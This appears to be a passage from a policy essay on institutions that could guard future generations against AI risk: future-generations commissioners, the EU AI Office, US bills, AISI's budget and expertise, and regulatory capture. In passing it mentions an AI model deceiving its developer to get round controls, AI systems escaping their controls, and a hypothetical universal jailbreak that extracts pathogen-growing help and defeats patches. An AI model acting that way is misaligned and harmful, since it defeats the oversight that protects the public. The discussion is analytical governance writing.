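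Israel's commissioner for future generations could examine bills, demand information from government bodies, and ask a parliamentary committee for reasonable time to prepare an opinion. Jones and colleagues call this last power an effective veto, because a government in a hurry may make concessions to avoid a delay. Smith describes it as a power to delay. Shoham, who held the office, recalled that he used it rarely and behind the scenes because it antagonised everyone.

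The Israeli remit ranged from education to technology but left out defence and foreign affairs. A modern office with the same exclusion would miss much of AI policy, which governments increasingly treat as a matter of national security.

Of these offices, Hungary's original commissioner was the closest to a litigant. The commissioner could investigate, demand an end to activity that damaged the environment, and take legislation that seemed unconstitutional to the constitutional or supreme court. The post's authority rested on the constitutional right to a healthy environment. The holder had to be a lawyer with expertise in environmental or conservation law who had not belonged to a political party in the previous four years. Fülöp's office dealt with more than 200 substantive complaints a year.

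The office could also suspend administrative decisions, but it never did. Smith learned from an interview that the office had too few staff to sustain such action and feared becoming part of the government it was supposed to oversee.

The Hungarian office had the strongest legal powers of the three commissioners and the narrowest remit. The two are probably connected, because a court can decide whether a factory violates a right to a healthy environment but would struggle to decide whether a budget is unfair to people in the twenty-second century. Supporters who want a guardian with both a general remit and the power to litigate would first have to write long-term interests into law in a form that judges could apply.

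### The M4 relief road

The best-known test of the Welsh commissioner's influence was a dispute over a motorway. The Welsh Government planned about 14 miles of new road south of Newport, at a cost of well over £1 billion, to relieve congestion on the M4. The route crossed the Gwent Levels, a historic wetland with several protected wildlife sites. A public inquiry opened in February 2017 and sat for about a year.

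Sophie Howe, then commissioner, submitted evidence against the scheme. She argued that ministers had not properly applied the 2015 Act to their own project, and that adding road capacity was an old answer to congestion which later generations would have to live with. In 2018 her office published *Transport Fit for Future Generations*, a report on how the region could spend the money on public transport, walking and cycling instead. She could contest the government's reading of the law and publicly propose an alternative, but she had no power to stop the road.

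The inquiry's inspector sided with the government and recommended building it, but in June 2019 the first minister, Mark Drakeford, refused. He gave the cost as one reason in his decision letter. He added that he would have rejected the scheme even if the money had been available, because he gave more weight than the inspector did to the environmental damage.

It is unclear how much Howe influenced this decision. Drakeford's environmental reasoning was close to hers, and he overrode the advice of an inspector who had spent a year on the evidence. The Act also gave opponents a legal standard to use against ministers, which they would otherwise have lacked. But wildlife and environmental groups had fought the road for years, and the budget was tight. Drakeford had also just replaced Carwyn Jones, who supported the scheme. A different first minister might well have approved the road after reading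 the same evidence from Howe.

The office seems to have strengthened one side of an existing argument, and a change of leader let that side win. Its contribution had some value, because projects of this size usually gain momentum that few officials are paid to question. But the case is weak evidence that a commissioner can stop a government determined to go ahead.

The road's supporters also believed they were helping future people, by giving them better transport and a stronger economy. They and Howe disagreed about what future people would need, and nobody could ask future people themselves.

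### Can anyone represent people who don't exist?

Ordinary representatives get their authority from voters, who can remove them. People born in 2090 can't choose or dismiss a commissioner, so some philosophers deny that a commissioner can represent them. Opponents in the Knesset also asked Shoham where he got the authority to decide what was good for people who had not been born, and some religious members suspected him of pressing a secular agenda.

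One reply is that the office gets its authority in the present, from an elected legislature that creates it, defines its powers and can abolish it. Smith calls this "derivative legitimacy", an idea borrowed from the French theorist Pierre Rosanvallon. A commissioner is in this respect like an auditor or an election watchdog, who are also unelected. This answers the charge that such an office is undemocratic, but it doesn't show that the office speaks for future people, since a legislature in 2026 has no more authority from them than a commissioner does.

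Philosophers have tried to fill that gap by loosening the idea of representation. González-Ricoy describes three routes:

- A court or international body might accept someone as a representative, even though the people represented can't.
- A living group might share interests with future people and act as their surrogate. Young people are the usual candidates.
- An independent and expert office might act as future people would in the same circumstances.

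Expertise and independence seem the most promising basis for a commissioner's claim to represent future people, though no one can verify that a commissioner acts as they would. Beckman (2025), in *Democratic Legitimacy and Decisions for the Future*, also argues that some claims to represent others are legitimate without authorisation. But he doubts that the living are ever likely to have the kind of authority over future people that would make democratic legitimacy an issue between them. If he is right, the objection loses much of its force, but so does the argument that democracy itself demands representation, and supporters would have to rely on arguments from justice.

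Correcting these representatives is a bigger problem than authorising them. Constituents can tell a member of parliament who misjudges what they want, but people in 2126 can't correct a commissioner who misjudges their interests today. The philosopher Anja Karnein fears that representatives could use the unborn to advance their own agendas, because the unborn can't contradict them. She has suggested appointing several representatives, perhaps with separate briefs for the near, medium and long term. Thompson relied more on the role itself, since people who take a job with a clear duty often come to act on it, particularly when others expect them to.

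Neither remedy is very strong, which is a good reason to limit the power of the office. Beckman and Uggla (2017), in *An Ombudsman for Future Generations, Legitimate and Effective?*, favour an ombudsman partly because the holder can't compel or punish anybody, which makes the post easier to reconcile with democracy and easier for governments to accept. Elected politicians can ignore a commissioner's bad advice, so it does limited damage. Letting a commissioner block laws indefinitely on behalf of people who can never reply would need a much better justification than anyone has yet offered.

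### What future people would want

Even an honest representative may not know what future people will want. People in the next century may value things nobody cares about now, or have little use for things people now make sacrifices to preserve. Thompson conceded that they might not want national parks. They will also disagree with one another, as people do now.

Thompson replied that ignorance about what future people will want has limits, since it is safe to assume that they will not want toxic chemicals, foul air or chronic disease. He also argued that this ignorance strengthens the case for protecting their institutions, because the less anyone knows about what future people will want, the more important it is that they can decide for themselves.

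Shoham similarly defended himself by saying that he tried to leave future generations the widest possible range of choices. Smith does not think this avoids politics. A secular environmentalist and an Orthodox legislator will disagree about which choices are worth keeping open. Focusing on "basic needs" raises the same problem, because somebody still has to decide what those needs are and who should pay to meet them. Treating future generations as a single client can also hide the fact that a policy helps most of them but leaves some with terrible lives.

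The objection that a guardian cannot know what future people will want is weak against one that tries to prevent an AI catastrophe, since almost anyone who might live later would want civilisation to survive and people to keep some control over it. It is much stronger against a guardian that says how far AI should replace human work or what part it should play in education, because reasonable people will want different things. This is awkward for supporters of a broad mandate. They say a general office is needed because specialists neglect the question of what kind of society technology should serve, but a claim to know future people's wishes is least believable on that question.

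A commissioner could still help with such questions by showing ministers which choices would be hard to reverse. This takes less insight into future tastes, but it does take a reasonable idea of what later governments will be able to undo.

### Bringing in the public

Smith's answer to both objections is to involve living citizens in the work of the office. He admits this looks odd, since voters' impatience is supposed to be one cause of the problem, but he argues that people's attitudes to the future depend on the setting. People think about the present when they fill in a ballot or pay an energy bill, but they may think differently when given several days, good information and a direct question about the long term.

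He recommends deliberative mini-publics, such as citizens' assemblies and juries. Organisers choose members at random, usually with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and education, so that the group resembles the population. Members hear from and question experts and campaigners, discuss the issue with the help of facilitators, and make recommendations. Random selection makes it harder for organised interests to fill the group with their supporters. Discussion also puts selfish arguments at a disadvantage, because a member who wants to shift a burden onto later generations has to defend that openly in front of strangers.

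An office could use an assembly to judge complaints or to decide which issues deserve its limited time. Smith wants the arrangement built into the office's routine, so that a commissioner can't call an assembly only when it suits them. He points to Polish cities where mayors promised to carry out any proposal that won more than 80% support in an assembly, and kept discretion over those with 50% to 80%.

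The offices Smith studied had done much less than this. Shoham's contact with the public was mostly publicity. Hungary's complaints system let citizens shape the office's workload, though complaints tend to come from people who are already confident and politically active. The Welsh commissioner consulted 1,300 people on a strategic plan through workshops, conversations and an online tool, but this kind of consultation rarely makes people face hard trade-offs or argue with those who disagree. John and MacAskill go further than Smith and propose a permanent "futures assembly", which no government had tried when they wrote. Its 50 to 250 randomly chosen citizens would serve for about two years on salaries like those of legislators.

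The evidence that deliberation leads people to think further ahead is encouraging but thin, and Smith asks for more systematic study. An assembly of living people can't authorise anyone on behalf of the unborn, but it can expose a commissioner's assumptions to people with different lives and beliefs. This partly makes up for the lack of correction from future generations. If Shoham could have shown that a random group of secular and religious Israelis had worked through a bill and shared his concern, the charge of secular bias would have been harder to sustain.

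Smith also expects a political benefit from involving citizens. Future people can't defend the office that speaks for them, and few lobby groups see a general-purpose guardian as important to their own cause. Citizens who have taken part in the office's work might defend it, and ministers might be less willing to ignore a recommendation that a cross-section of voters helped write.

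## The case for a regulator or a combined design

AISI can tell a company that its safeguards have failed, and the Welsh commissioner can tell ministers that a plan is unfair to later generations, but neither can stop a company from releasing a dangerous model. On one view, neither is really a guardian, so the job needs a regulator with legal powers over developers. On another, the two kinds of institution should share the work, with specialists establishing the facts and an office for the future or a parliamentary committee asking what they mean for later generations.

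The argument for a regulator is that persuasion can fail. OpenAI and Anthropic chose to make the repairs that AISI and CAISI prompted in 2025. A company that is losing ground to a rival, or that thinks the testers are wrong, may refuse, and a single refusal could lead to irreversible harm.

Governments may also end up blocking models with or without a regulator. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities on its own. On 12 June, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, the US government issued an export-control directive that cut off non-citizens from Mythos and another Anthropic model, Fable. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reported that Anthropic then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release with no established rules. Officials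 who are alarmed by a model and have no AI law will use whatever other law is available. Supporters of a regulator would rather give them a law written for the purpose, with published tests and deadlines.

### The EU AI Office

The EU already has something close to this. Its AI Act puts duties on companies that supply general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The duties are heavier for models with "systemic risk", a category presumed to include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Developers of these models must test them, reduce the risks, protect them against theft and report serious incidents. The duties took effect in August 2025, but the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, could enforce them only from 2 August 2026.

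The Office can demand documents from a developer. If the documents don't show whether the developer is complying, or if the Office is investigating a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and insist on access, even to source code. The Commission can then tell the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The Act calls these instructions "requests", but the Commission can fine a developer for ignoring one, by up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

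The Act does not require developers to get approval before releasing a model or to hire an outside evaluator. The Commission's orders apply only to the European market. These powers are four months old, so there is little evidence yet of how well officials will use them.

The EU AI Act does define harm unusually broadly. CSIS compared it with American state bills, which define catastrophe by thresholds such as 50 to 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage. The Act also covers large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. This matters for the long term because AI could give a few people unaccountable power without killing anyone.

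### Three proposals in Congress

American policy in 2026 has mostly relied on voluntary agreements. An executive order in June set up a voluntary scheme to give the government early access to models, and CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to the companies whose models it tests before release. In September six companies signed a voluntary accord with President Trump on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that at the launch the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

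Some members of Congress want to go further, and *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals, none of which is law yet. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system of evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. According to a summary of the July version (Office of Rep. Trahan, 2026), the bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to receive incident reports and license private organisations to check developers. That version's definition of a "critical safety incident" included some events in which nobody had yet been hurt, such as a model deceiving its developer to get round controls in a way that made a catastrophe materially more likely. Trahan has since revised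 the bill.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would go further by requiring approval before any advanced model is released. Like FRONTIER, it leaves the checking to independent organisations.

The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would put government evaluators inside AI companies. They would test models before the developer used them internally as well as before release. The earlier test matters because a loss of control could begin inside the company. The draft would let CAISI set "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and require human oversight of AI development. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect allow CAISI to ban fully automated AI research.

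That makes SAFE the closest of the three to a guardian of the long term, since it would let officials slow development until other institutions caught up. Its weakness is that, although the commerce secretary could issue emergency halts almost at once, most of the other measures would start 18 months after the law passed. If models' cyber abilities keep growing at the rate AISI estimated in February, the length of cyber task they can complete would double nearly four times in those 18 months.

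The states' record is also discouraging for anyone who wants strict rules. California's governor vetoed a 2024 bill that would have required developers to be able to fully shut down a model, and CSIS found no such duty in the newer state bills it examined. California and New York both dropped mandatory outside evaluation before their laws were final, although Illinois kept it. Legislators have mostly passed requirements close to what the leading companies already do.

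### A self-regulator on the Wall Street model

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body that would regulate AI companies, including his own. *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* models the body on FINRA, the private organisation that regulates American stockbrokers. The brokerage industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it.

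Under this plan, developers would share frontier models with the body up to 30 days before release, voluntarily at first. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before its developer could sell it in the United States, wherever it came from and whether its weights were open or closed. The body would update the tests often, perhaps every quarter at first, and would eventually write its own so that developers could not prepare for them. If the danger became serious enough, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies. Hassabis told Axios he wanted independent members to hold a majority on the board.

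Executives including Microsoft's Satya Nadella endorsed the idea, according to Fortune (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic prefers a public agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with power to block unsafe models. But Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Hassabis and OpenAI's Sam Altman all now accept outside testing and some body that can limit access to dangerous models. Few industries ask for such oversight, though a company may well accept a regulator more readily when the industry pays for it.

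Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, think the FINRA model could work if its designers deal with the conflict of interest created by industry funding at the start. They compare it to the conflict at credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, when the agencies' income came from the firms whose securities they rated. Under their proposal, no industry money would go towards defining what counts as "safe". Companies would pay for shared testing tools, and institutions with a record of public-interest work would run the evaluations. Each company would commit both money and access for several years, so that it couldn't quietly withdraw either.

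The comparison with FINRA is also difficult because FINRA can do useful work after the event. When a stockbroker breaks the rules, clients usually lose money, and a regulator can often get some of it back. A body guarding against irreversible harm has to act beforehand. Because a single test result is still a weak basis for a certificate, Nguyen and colleagues would have the body certify developers' processes and continuous monitoring instead.

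### Britain

Labour's 2024 election manifesto promised binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. Later that year Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said that a bill would make the companies' voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, meaning one that ministers fund but do not run day to day. No such law has followed. In October 2026, *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) described the institute as "treading a delicate path" as calls for regulation grew louder.

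Britain therefore has one of the most experienced teams of testers in any government, but the team has no legal power. Kyle's plan would have changed that, but it did not specifically address what the present owes to later generations. Hassabis does not address this either, though he admits that questions about values and meaning "cannot and should not be left to technologists alone". Supporters of a combined design think some institution should be responsible for asking these questions.

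### Dividing the work

British proposals for the second half of a combined design mostly predate AISI. Anderson recommended a House of Lords Committee for Future Generations. It would take evidence and make recommendations like an ordinary select committee, but would give more attention to current and planned legislation. The Lords suits this work because its members don't face elections and they already see the chamber as a source of continuity. The Foundation for Democracy and Sustainable Development later submitted a proposal for such a committee, backed by 33 peers.

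Jones and colleagues prefer a joint committee of both houses, modelled on the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which checks every government bill against human rights law. The new committee would check bills against the interests of future generations, and departments would have to describe a bill's long-term risks in the notes published with it. Research centres that study catastrophic risk would supply an expert panel, which the government could later make an official advisory body. The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management, which advises on another very long-lived danger, is a precedent.

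Neither committee would automatically hear about a dangerous AI model, because they would examine bills, and a company can release a model without any bill going through parliament. For the design to work on AI, someone would need to have a duty to report the facts to the committee.

Anderson comes closer to this by proposing a UK-wide commissioner for future generations, who might sit alongside the Committee on Climate Change and the Natural Capital Committee in one advisory system. The commissioner would bring the general duty to later generations, and the two committees would supply the science. The system might report to the prime minister or to a cabinet minister for the future. AISI would fit well into it, particularly now that it belongs to the Cabinet Office.

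Anderson thinks an advisory role is more realistic than the power to go to court, because the law defines the rights of future people less precisely than it defines, say, equal pay.

The remaining piece is an institute established by statute. Arm's-length bodies in Britain usually have to lay an annual report before parliament, so Kyle's plan would probably have given MPs a regular occasion to question the testers. Roll Call reported that a draft US bill from June 2026 would have written CAISI into law, with a director and $100 million a year for three years. CAISI's standards would still have been voluntary. A statute gives an institute a firmer legal basis, but the institute's power over companies depends on what else the statute contains.

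### A hypothetical release

In a hypothetical case, an American developer plans to release a new model in three weeks on its website in Britain, the EU and the United States. AISI's testers find a universal jailbreak that gets the model to give detailed help with growing a dangerous pathogen. The developer patches the flaw, but the testers break the patch within a day. The developer decides to keep its launch date.

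When the result comes in, AISI can report it privately to the developer, warn ministers and offer to test another repair. The Welsh commissioner has no right to be told and probably never hears about it. The EU AI Office should at least know that the model exists, because developers must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the computing threshold. But it has no automatic right to AISI's findings, and AISI's confidentiality terms with the developer may prevent AISI from sharing them. Under a combined design, the law could require AISI to send the result in confidence to a commissioner or parliamentary committee within days.

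The differences grow if the developer refuses to wait. AISI can't order a delay, and no AI law lets ministers order one either. They can ask for one or threaten to go public. After a public warning, the company might deny AISI access to its next model, and criminals would know that the safeguards can be bypassed.

If the Welsh commissioner did find out, the commissioner could offer the developer some advice, though the developer could ignore it. The 2015 Act lets the commissioner assist anyone whose actions may contribute to the Welsh well-being goals, and Anderson takes this to include private businesses.

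The AI Office's authority before the launch is uncertain, because the Act exempts research and testing on a model before it reaches the market. Officials could ask questions and remind the developer of the duties that will apply at release. A developer that has signed the EU's code of practice has also promised to go ahead only if the risks are acceptable, but the developer decides whether they are.

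The powers of a combined design at this point would depend on the statute. With only the powers in the British proposals, a committee could question the minister and the developer and then publish its opinion. If the statute also let a minister suspend a release for a few weeks because of a failed test, the committee could press the minister to use that power or explain why not. The committee would have to work much faster than parliamentary committees normally do.

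Once the model is released, the AI Office can demand the test records, evaluate the model and negotiate a repair, and the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model in Europe and impose a fine. This could take weeks or months, during which people could keep using the model, and customers in Britain would still have it after a European withdrawal. AISI can test the public version and publish what it finds. The Welsh commissioner can now act if, for example, a Welsh health board wants to buy the product. A formal review could recommend against the purchase, and the board would have to follow the recommendation or publish its reasons for refusing.

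If the developer had instead released the model's weights for anyone to download, an order to withdraw the model would achieve very little. Only a power to stop the release beforehand would help, and none of the three existing bodies clearly has that power. This is the best argument for a licensing law like the MONITOR Act.

The example favors the regulator because almost everyone alive would want this release delayed, including people with no special concern for future generations. The office for the future would add more in a harder case. Suppose the safeguards worked perfectly and the model was so capable that a government planned to replace most of its officials with it. AISI would have no failed test to report and the AI Office might have no breach to punish, but someone should still ask whether a later government could reverse the change.

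### Objections

Opponents of compulsory powers worry that they would make companies less candid. A statute can require a company to hand over a model, but it can't easily make an engineer volunteer that one part of the safeguards has always looked fragile. If a bad result could stop a launch, the company's lawyers might want to approve every conversation with the regulator.

This is a real drawback, but it's easy to overstate. Nguyen and colleagues point out that American testers now get access at each company's discretion, one release at a time, so companies are candid only for as long as they choose to be. Experience also suggests that legal threats can produce cooperation. After the government froze Anthropic's models in June 2026, OpenAI agreed to limit GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners at launch, hoping to avoid the same treatment, and released it publicly after testing with the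 Commerce Department. However, OpenAI may have been more compliant than candid.

Separating the jobs might preserve some of the frankness. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft, while a different agency investigates accidents and has no power to punish anyone. AISI could likewise remain a tester and leave blocking to a regulator. Companies would still know that a serious finding might reach the regulator, so the separation would only partly reassure them.

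A different complaint about combined designs is that they add vetoes and blur responsibility. If an institute, a commissioner and a committee could each hold up a release, a harmless model might need three approvals, and later generations could also lose out if the delayed model would have sped up medical research. After a disaster, the institute could say it had only supplied the facts, and the committee could say it had relied on the institute. The philosopher Rupert Read proposed a third house of parliament, made up of randomly chosen citizens who could veto laws on behalf of future people. Jones and colleagues rejected the proposal, partly because earlier bodies with veto powers had not lasted.

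The complaint is a good objection to a design with several vetoes. It is much weaker if one named official decides by a fixed date, and the others can only advise and require that official to give reasons. Voters would then know whom to blame. The drawback is that the official could reject the future office's advice every time, as can happen to the Welsh commissioner, and the outcome would depend on whether the official was willing to use the power to stop a release.

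## How much technical knowledge a guardian needs

A commissioner or committee that advises on a dangerous model has to understand what the testers found, but people disagree about how much technical knowledge that takes. Some think a guardian must be able to test models itself, because an office that can't will end up repeating whatever the last expert told it. Others think it only has to be able to question the testers, as a judge can question a forensic scientist without knowing how to sequence DNA.

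In July 2026, AISI warned that low-budget tests can make a model's cyber abilities look weaker than they are, and that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive", according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026). A member of parliament with no technical training can use this warning by asking testers how much computing they paid for and whether more would have changed the result. But the MP only knows to ask because somebody with technical skill worked out that the amount of computing can affect the result.

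Somebody has to do the testing. Whether the testers need to work in the guardian's own office depends a good deal on money.

### What each body has to spend

DSIT (2025) put AISI's budget at £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30, and described the later funding as maintaining current operations. At 2% annual inflation, £60 million would buy about 6% less in 2029/30 than in 2026/27.

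In October 2026 the chancellor, John Healey, added £120 million to AISI's funding. Neither HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) nor Koopman's *Budget 2026* (2026), a report on the Budget speech four days later, gave a period for this money. It would raise AISI's funding from £60 million to £100 million a year if spread over the three financial years to March 2030, but would add only £12 million a year if spread over ten years.

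The figure of more than 100 technical staff at the AI Security Institute (AISI), which DSIT (2026) also gives in its annual report, excludes policy and operations staff, so it doesn't show what share of the workforce is technical. AISI's *Expression of Interest*, a job advert, offers most recruits between £65,000 and £145,000. The role falls outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists, and nearly half of the top salary is a "technical allowance" added to a base of £74,605. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri say AISI pays less than the private sector.

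The American centre started with $10 million, and the draft bill of June 2026 would have given it $100 million a year. Ordinary federal pay scales top out just under $200,000. In 2024 the European Commission planned an AI Office of about 140 people, including lawyers, economists and policy staff as well as technologists, because the office has to enforce the AI Act.

The future-generations bodies are much smaller. The Welsh commissioner's office has run on about £1.5 million a year, with roughly 30 staff. AISI spends that much in about nine days. Emerging Europe's *Who speaks for tomorrow?* reports that the Welsh Act now covers 56 public bodies and that the commissioner, Derek Walker, handles around 800 requests for advice a year, or about three every working day. Finland's committee has a staff of three.

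### Eight evaluators and no models

If the Welsh commissioner spent the whole budget on senior evaluators at AISI's top rate, each would receive a salary of £145,000. The employer would also pay about £21,600 in pension contributions, at 28.97% of base salary, and about £21,000 in national insurance. At a total of nearly £188,000 each, a budget of £1.5 million would employ eight people and £2 million would employ ten.

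The eight would have no office, no computing and no colleagues to answer the 800 requests. AISI's accounts give a rough idea of how much more money they would need. It has £66 million and more than 100 technical staff, which comes to slightly less than £660,000 each. Even if all of them earned the top salary, about 70% of the money would go on other things, such as computing, laboratory work and support staff. At that ratio, the whole Welsh budget would pay for two fully equipped evaluators. This estimate is crude because AISI also funds outside researchers, which a commissioner wouldn't have to do, but even with half the overhead the team would be very small.

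Some testing is cheap. Testing a closed model on AISI's simulated network attack costs about $85 a run, so ten runs would cost less than $1,000, and the Inspect software is free. A commissioner with one good engineer could repeat a published test on a model that is already on sale.

The commissioner couldn't buy an unreleased model or the helpful-only version that AISI's testers ask for. AISI uses its "priority access to top models" to attract recruits. A small office in Cardiff with no background in national security would have little to offer in return for such access. Trying to become a small version of AISI looks like a poor use of a future-generations body's money.

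### The institutes' own shortfall

The research group Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, roughly 80 times AISI's entire budget for the following year. OpenAI is only one of the developers whose models AISI tests.

Under the October package, OpenAI and Anthropic are to give a new British AI Biosecurity Lab, which is separate from AISI, up to £200 million in credits for using their models. The full amount would be more than three times what the government had planned to spend on AISI in a year, although the credits probably cost the companies much less than their face value.

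Checking a model costs far less than building one, so AISI doesn't need to match the developers, just as an auditor is usually smaller than the bank it audits. But the warning about cheap tests suggests that the cost of a trustworthy check may be rising, and AISI has to spread its staff across many models and kinds of risk. Cavanaugh and Camilleri worry that AISI will be overstretched, and would keep it out of jobs such as funding research or leading the use of AI in public services. Competition for staff may also increase. Koopman reports that the Budget included £40 million for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems that escape their intended controls. The unit will presumably want to hire many of the same people as AISI.

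Even AISI doesn't fully have what the stricter view requires, because its testers still rely on the developers' engineers for some information about a model. Every guardian depends to some extent on questioning people who know more than it does, and guardians differ mainly in how well they can judge the answers.

### Borrowing expertise

British climate policy is probably the best evidence that a small body can handle a technical subject well. The Climate Change Committee, which parliament created in 2008, advises on five-year limits on the country's emissions. It has a few dozen staff and does not run its own models of the global climate. It bases its recommendations on published science and on studies it commissions from universities and consultancies, and ministers must respond to them. In May 2019 it recommended cutting net emissions to zero by 2050, and parliament made that target law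 the following month. Governments have been much slower to adopt policies to meet the target, but that hardly shows the committee lacked knowledge.

But the example makes the looser view look stronger than it is. The committee's members include climate scientists and economists, so it has technical expertise of its own. It also relies on public science, in which thousands of researchers check one another's work and can measure the climate without an oil company's permission. By contrast, much of the best evidence about a frontier model belongs to the company that made it.

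The US Congress faced a similar problem of secrecy. Its Office of Technology Assessment, which operated from the early 1970s until 1995, had fewer than 200 staff and relied heavily on contractors and on an outside panel for each study. In 1984 it commissioned the physicist Ashton Carter to assess Ronald Reagan's planned shield against nuclear missiles. Carter concluded that a perfect or nearly perfect defence was too remote a prospect to base policy on. Pentagon officials wanted the paper withdrawn, but the office had other experts review it and stood by it.

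Members of Congress could use Carter's analysis even though they could not have done it themselves. The analysis worked because Carter could see classified studies and because the office protected the work afterwards. If a commissioner hires a brilliant consultant to assess a frontier model but can't get the consultant access to it, the commissioner will mostly get an intelligent summary of what the company has already published.

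Commissioned studies can also be slow. Finland's committee asked Risto Linturi and colleagues to assess 100 emerging technologies, a job its own staff could not have done. The first edition came out in 2013 and the next in 2018. That pace might suit energy or transport, but a guardian relying on a five-year-old survey of AI would know little about current models.

Secondments are quicker. The British parliament's science office brings in doctoral students for about three months to write briefings for members. AISI already takes some staff on secondment, and it could similarly lend a commissioner an evaluator for six months. But secondees return to their employer, so someone on loan from AISI may hesitate to tell the commissioner that AISI's last report was poor. Someone on loan from a developer would have a worse conflict.

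Advisory panels cause trouble when the people in charge can't tell which advice to trust. The Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM) started work in 2003 with members from deliberately varied backgrounds, and a House of Lords committee complained that it lacked technical expertise. In 2005 one scientist resigned from CoRWM and ministers dismissed another, after both had objected to how it handled the science. CoRWM then made more use of outside specialists, and in 2006 it recommended deep burial, which is still the government's policy. Its varied membership may have helped with public trust, but it took the science seriously enough only after a public dispute.

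This suggests that a future-generations body needs perhaps two specialists of its own. At AISI's top rate they would cost about £375,000, or a quarter of the Welsh body's budget, which would be difficult but possible to fund. They would mainly read AISI's reports, notice when a reassuring result came from a low-effort test, and know whom to contact about it. They would run few tests themselves. They would also need a legal right to see confidential results, because otherwise they could read only the published versions.

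### Where technical skill runs out

The radioactive waste committee also sensibly separated facts from values. Specialists scored each option on criteria such as safety and cost. After hearing from panels of citizens, the committee decided how much each criterion should count. Testers at AI safety institutes and a future-generations body could divide a decision about AI in a similar way.

Expertise in machine learning gives no one special authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. Suppose experts agreed that AI carried a 0.1% chance of irreversible catastrophe each year, though no test can produce such a number today. If the risk stayed the same for a century, the total chance of catastrophe would be nearly 10%. Someone with an incurable disease might accept that for the sake of faster medical research, while someone thinking about their great-grandchildren might not.

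When experts are unsure, governments also have to decide who must prove what. AISI has said that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). Governments that fully accept this assessment could still disagree about whether developers should stop until they have that proof or carry on until somebody proves there is a danger.

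Questions about sharing gains and losses between generations are even further from anything a laboratory can measure. Economists usually handle them with a discount rate, the percentage by which a benefit or harm counts for less with each year of delay. At a rate r, a harm of size H that arrives in t years counts today as H/(1 + r)^t. Nicholas Stern used a rate of about 1.4% in his 2006 review of climate change for the British government, while the American economist William Nordhaus preferred a rate nearer 5.5%. Damage of £1 million a century from now counts as about £249,000 today at Stern's rate and less than £5,000 at Nordhaus's.

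The two men disagreed partly about how much richer later generations will be, which is a matter of forecasting, and partly about whether a person's welfare should count for less simply because that person lives later, which no forecast can settle. They were not arguing about how the atmosphere works. AI makes the forecast matter more. If AI is likely to make people in 2126 extremely rich, people today have less reason to make sacrifices to enrich them further, but as much reason as ever to avoid a catastrophe that would leave them with nothing.

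The October package also includes £10 million a year to study how AI will change jobs. Good research could show which workers will lose out and roughly when, but not whether the government should compensate them out of gains it might otherwise invest for their grandchildren.

Technical and moral questions overlap in practice. Testers make value judgements when they decide which risks deserve their limited time, and moral arguments often depend on technical facts, especially on whether a decision can be reversed. A commissioner who believes that a company can recall an open-weight model after release will misjudge the risks of releasing one, even with a wise view of duties to the unborn. So a body that deals only with values still needs enough technical knowledge to get the facts right.

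### Evidence that would settle it

A fairly cheap experiment could test how much knowledge is enough. AISI could take a set of its old reports and plant serious flaws in some of them, such as using too little computing power in the tests or testing only the version of the model that refuses dangerous requests. Generalists working alone, generalists with two specialists, and practising evaluators would each read the reports and question the people who wrote them. If the mixed groups caught nearly as many flaws as the evaluators, a future-generations body could manage with a couple of specialists. If the mixed groups missed most of the flaws, the stricter view would look much more plausible.

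If OpenAI and Anthropic didn't know about the weaknesses that AISI and CAISI found in 2025, questioning the companies would not have revealed them. That is strong evidence that somebody outside the companies has to run tests, but it isn't evidence that the guardian has to run them. For that, there would have to be cases in which a commissioner or committee saw an alarming result in time and failed to understand it. The Welsh commissioner can't provide such a case, having no right to see the results.

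## Dependence on the AI companies

AI safety institutes depend on the companies for early access to models, and in 2024 Iyer reported fears that this dependence would lead to capture. The fears are reasonable, but the dependence doesn't prove that an institute has been captured. An institute might praise a model's safeguards because it has been captured or because the safeguards are good.

### Telling capture from suspicion

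Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, the editors of *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2013), thought people were too quick to call an agency captured, often because an industry liked what the agency did. They wanted an accuser to show three things:

- There is a public interest that the accuser can state and defend.
- Policy has moved away from that interest and towards what the industry wants.
- The industry meant to bring about the change and did something that plausibly caused it.

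Causation is usually the hardest part to prove. Ministers who want economic growth may go easy on AI companies without any company asking them to, and the result would look much the same from outside.

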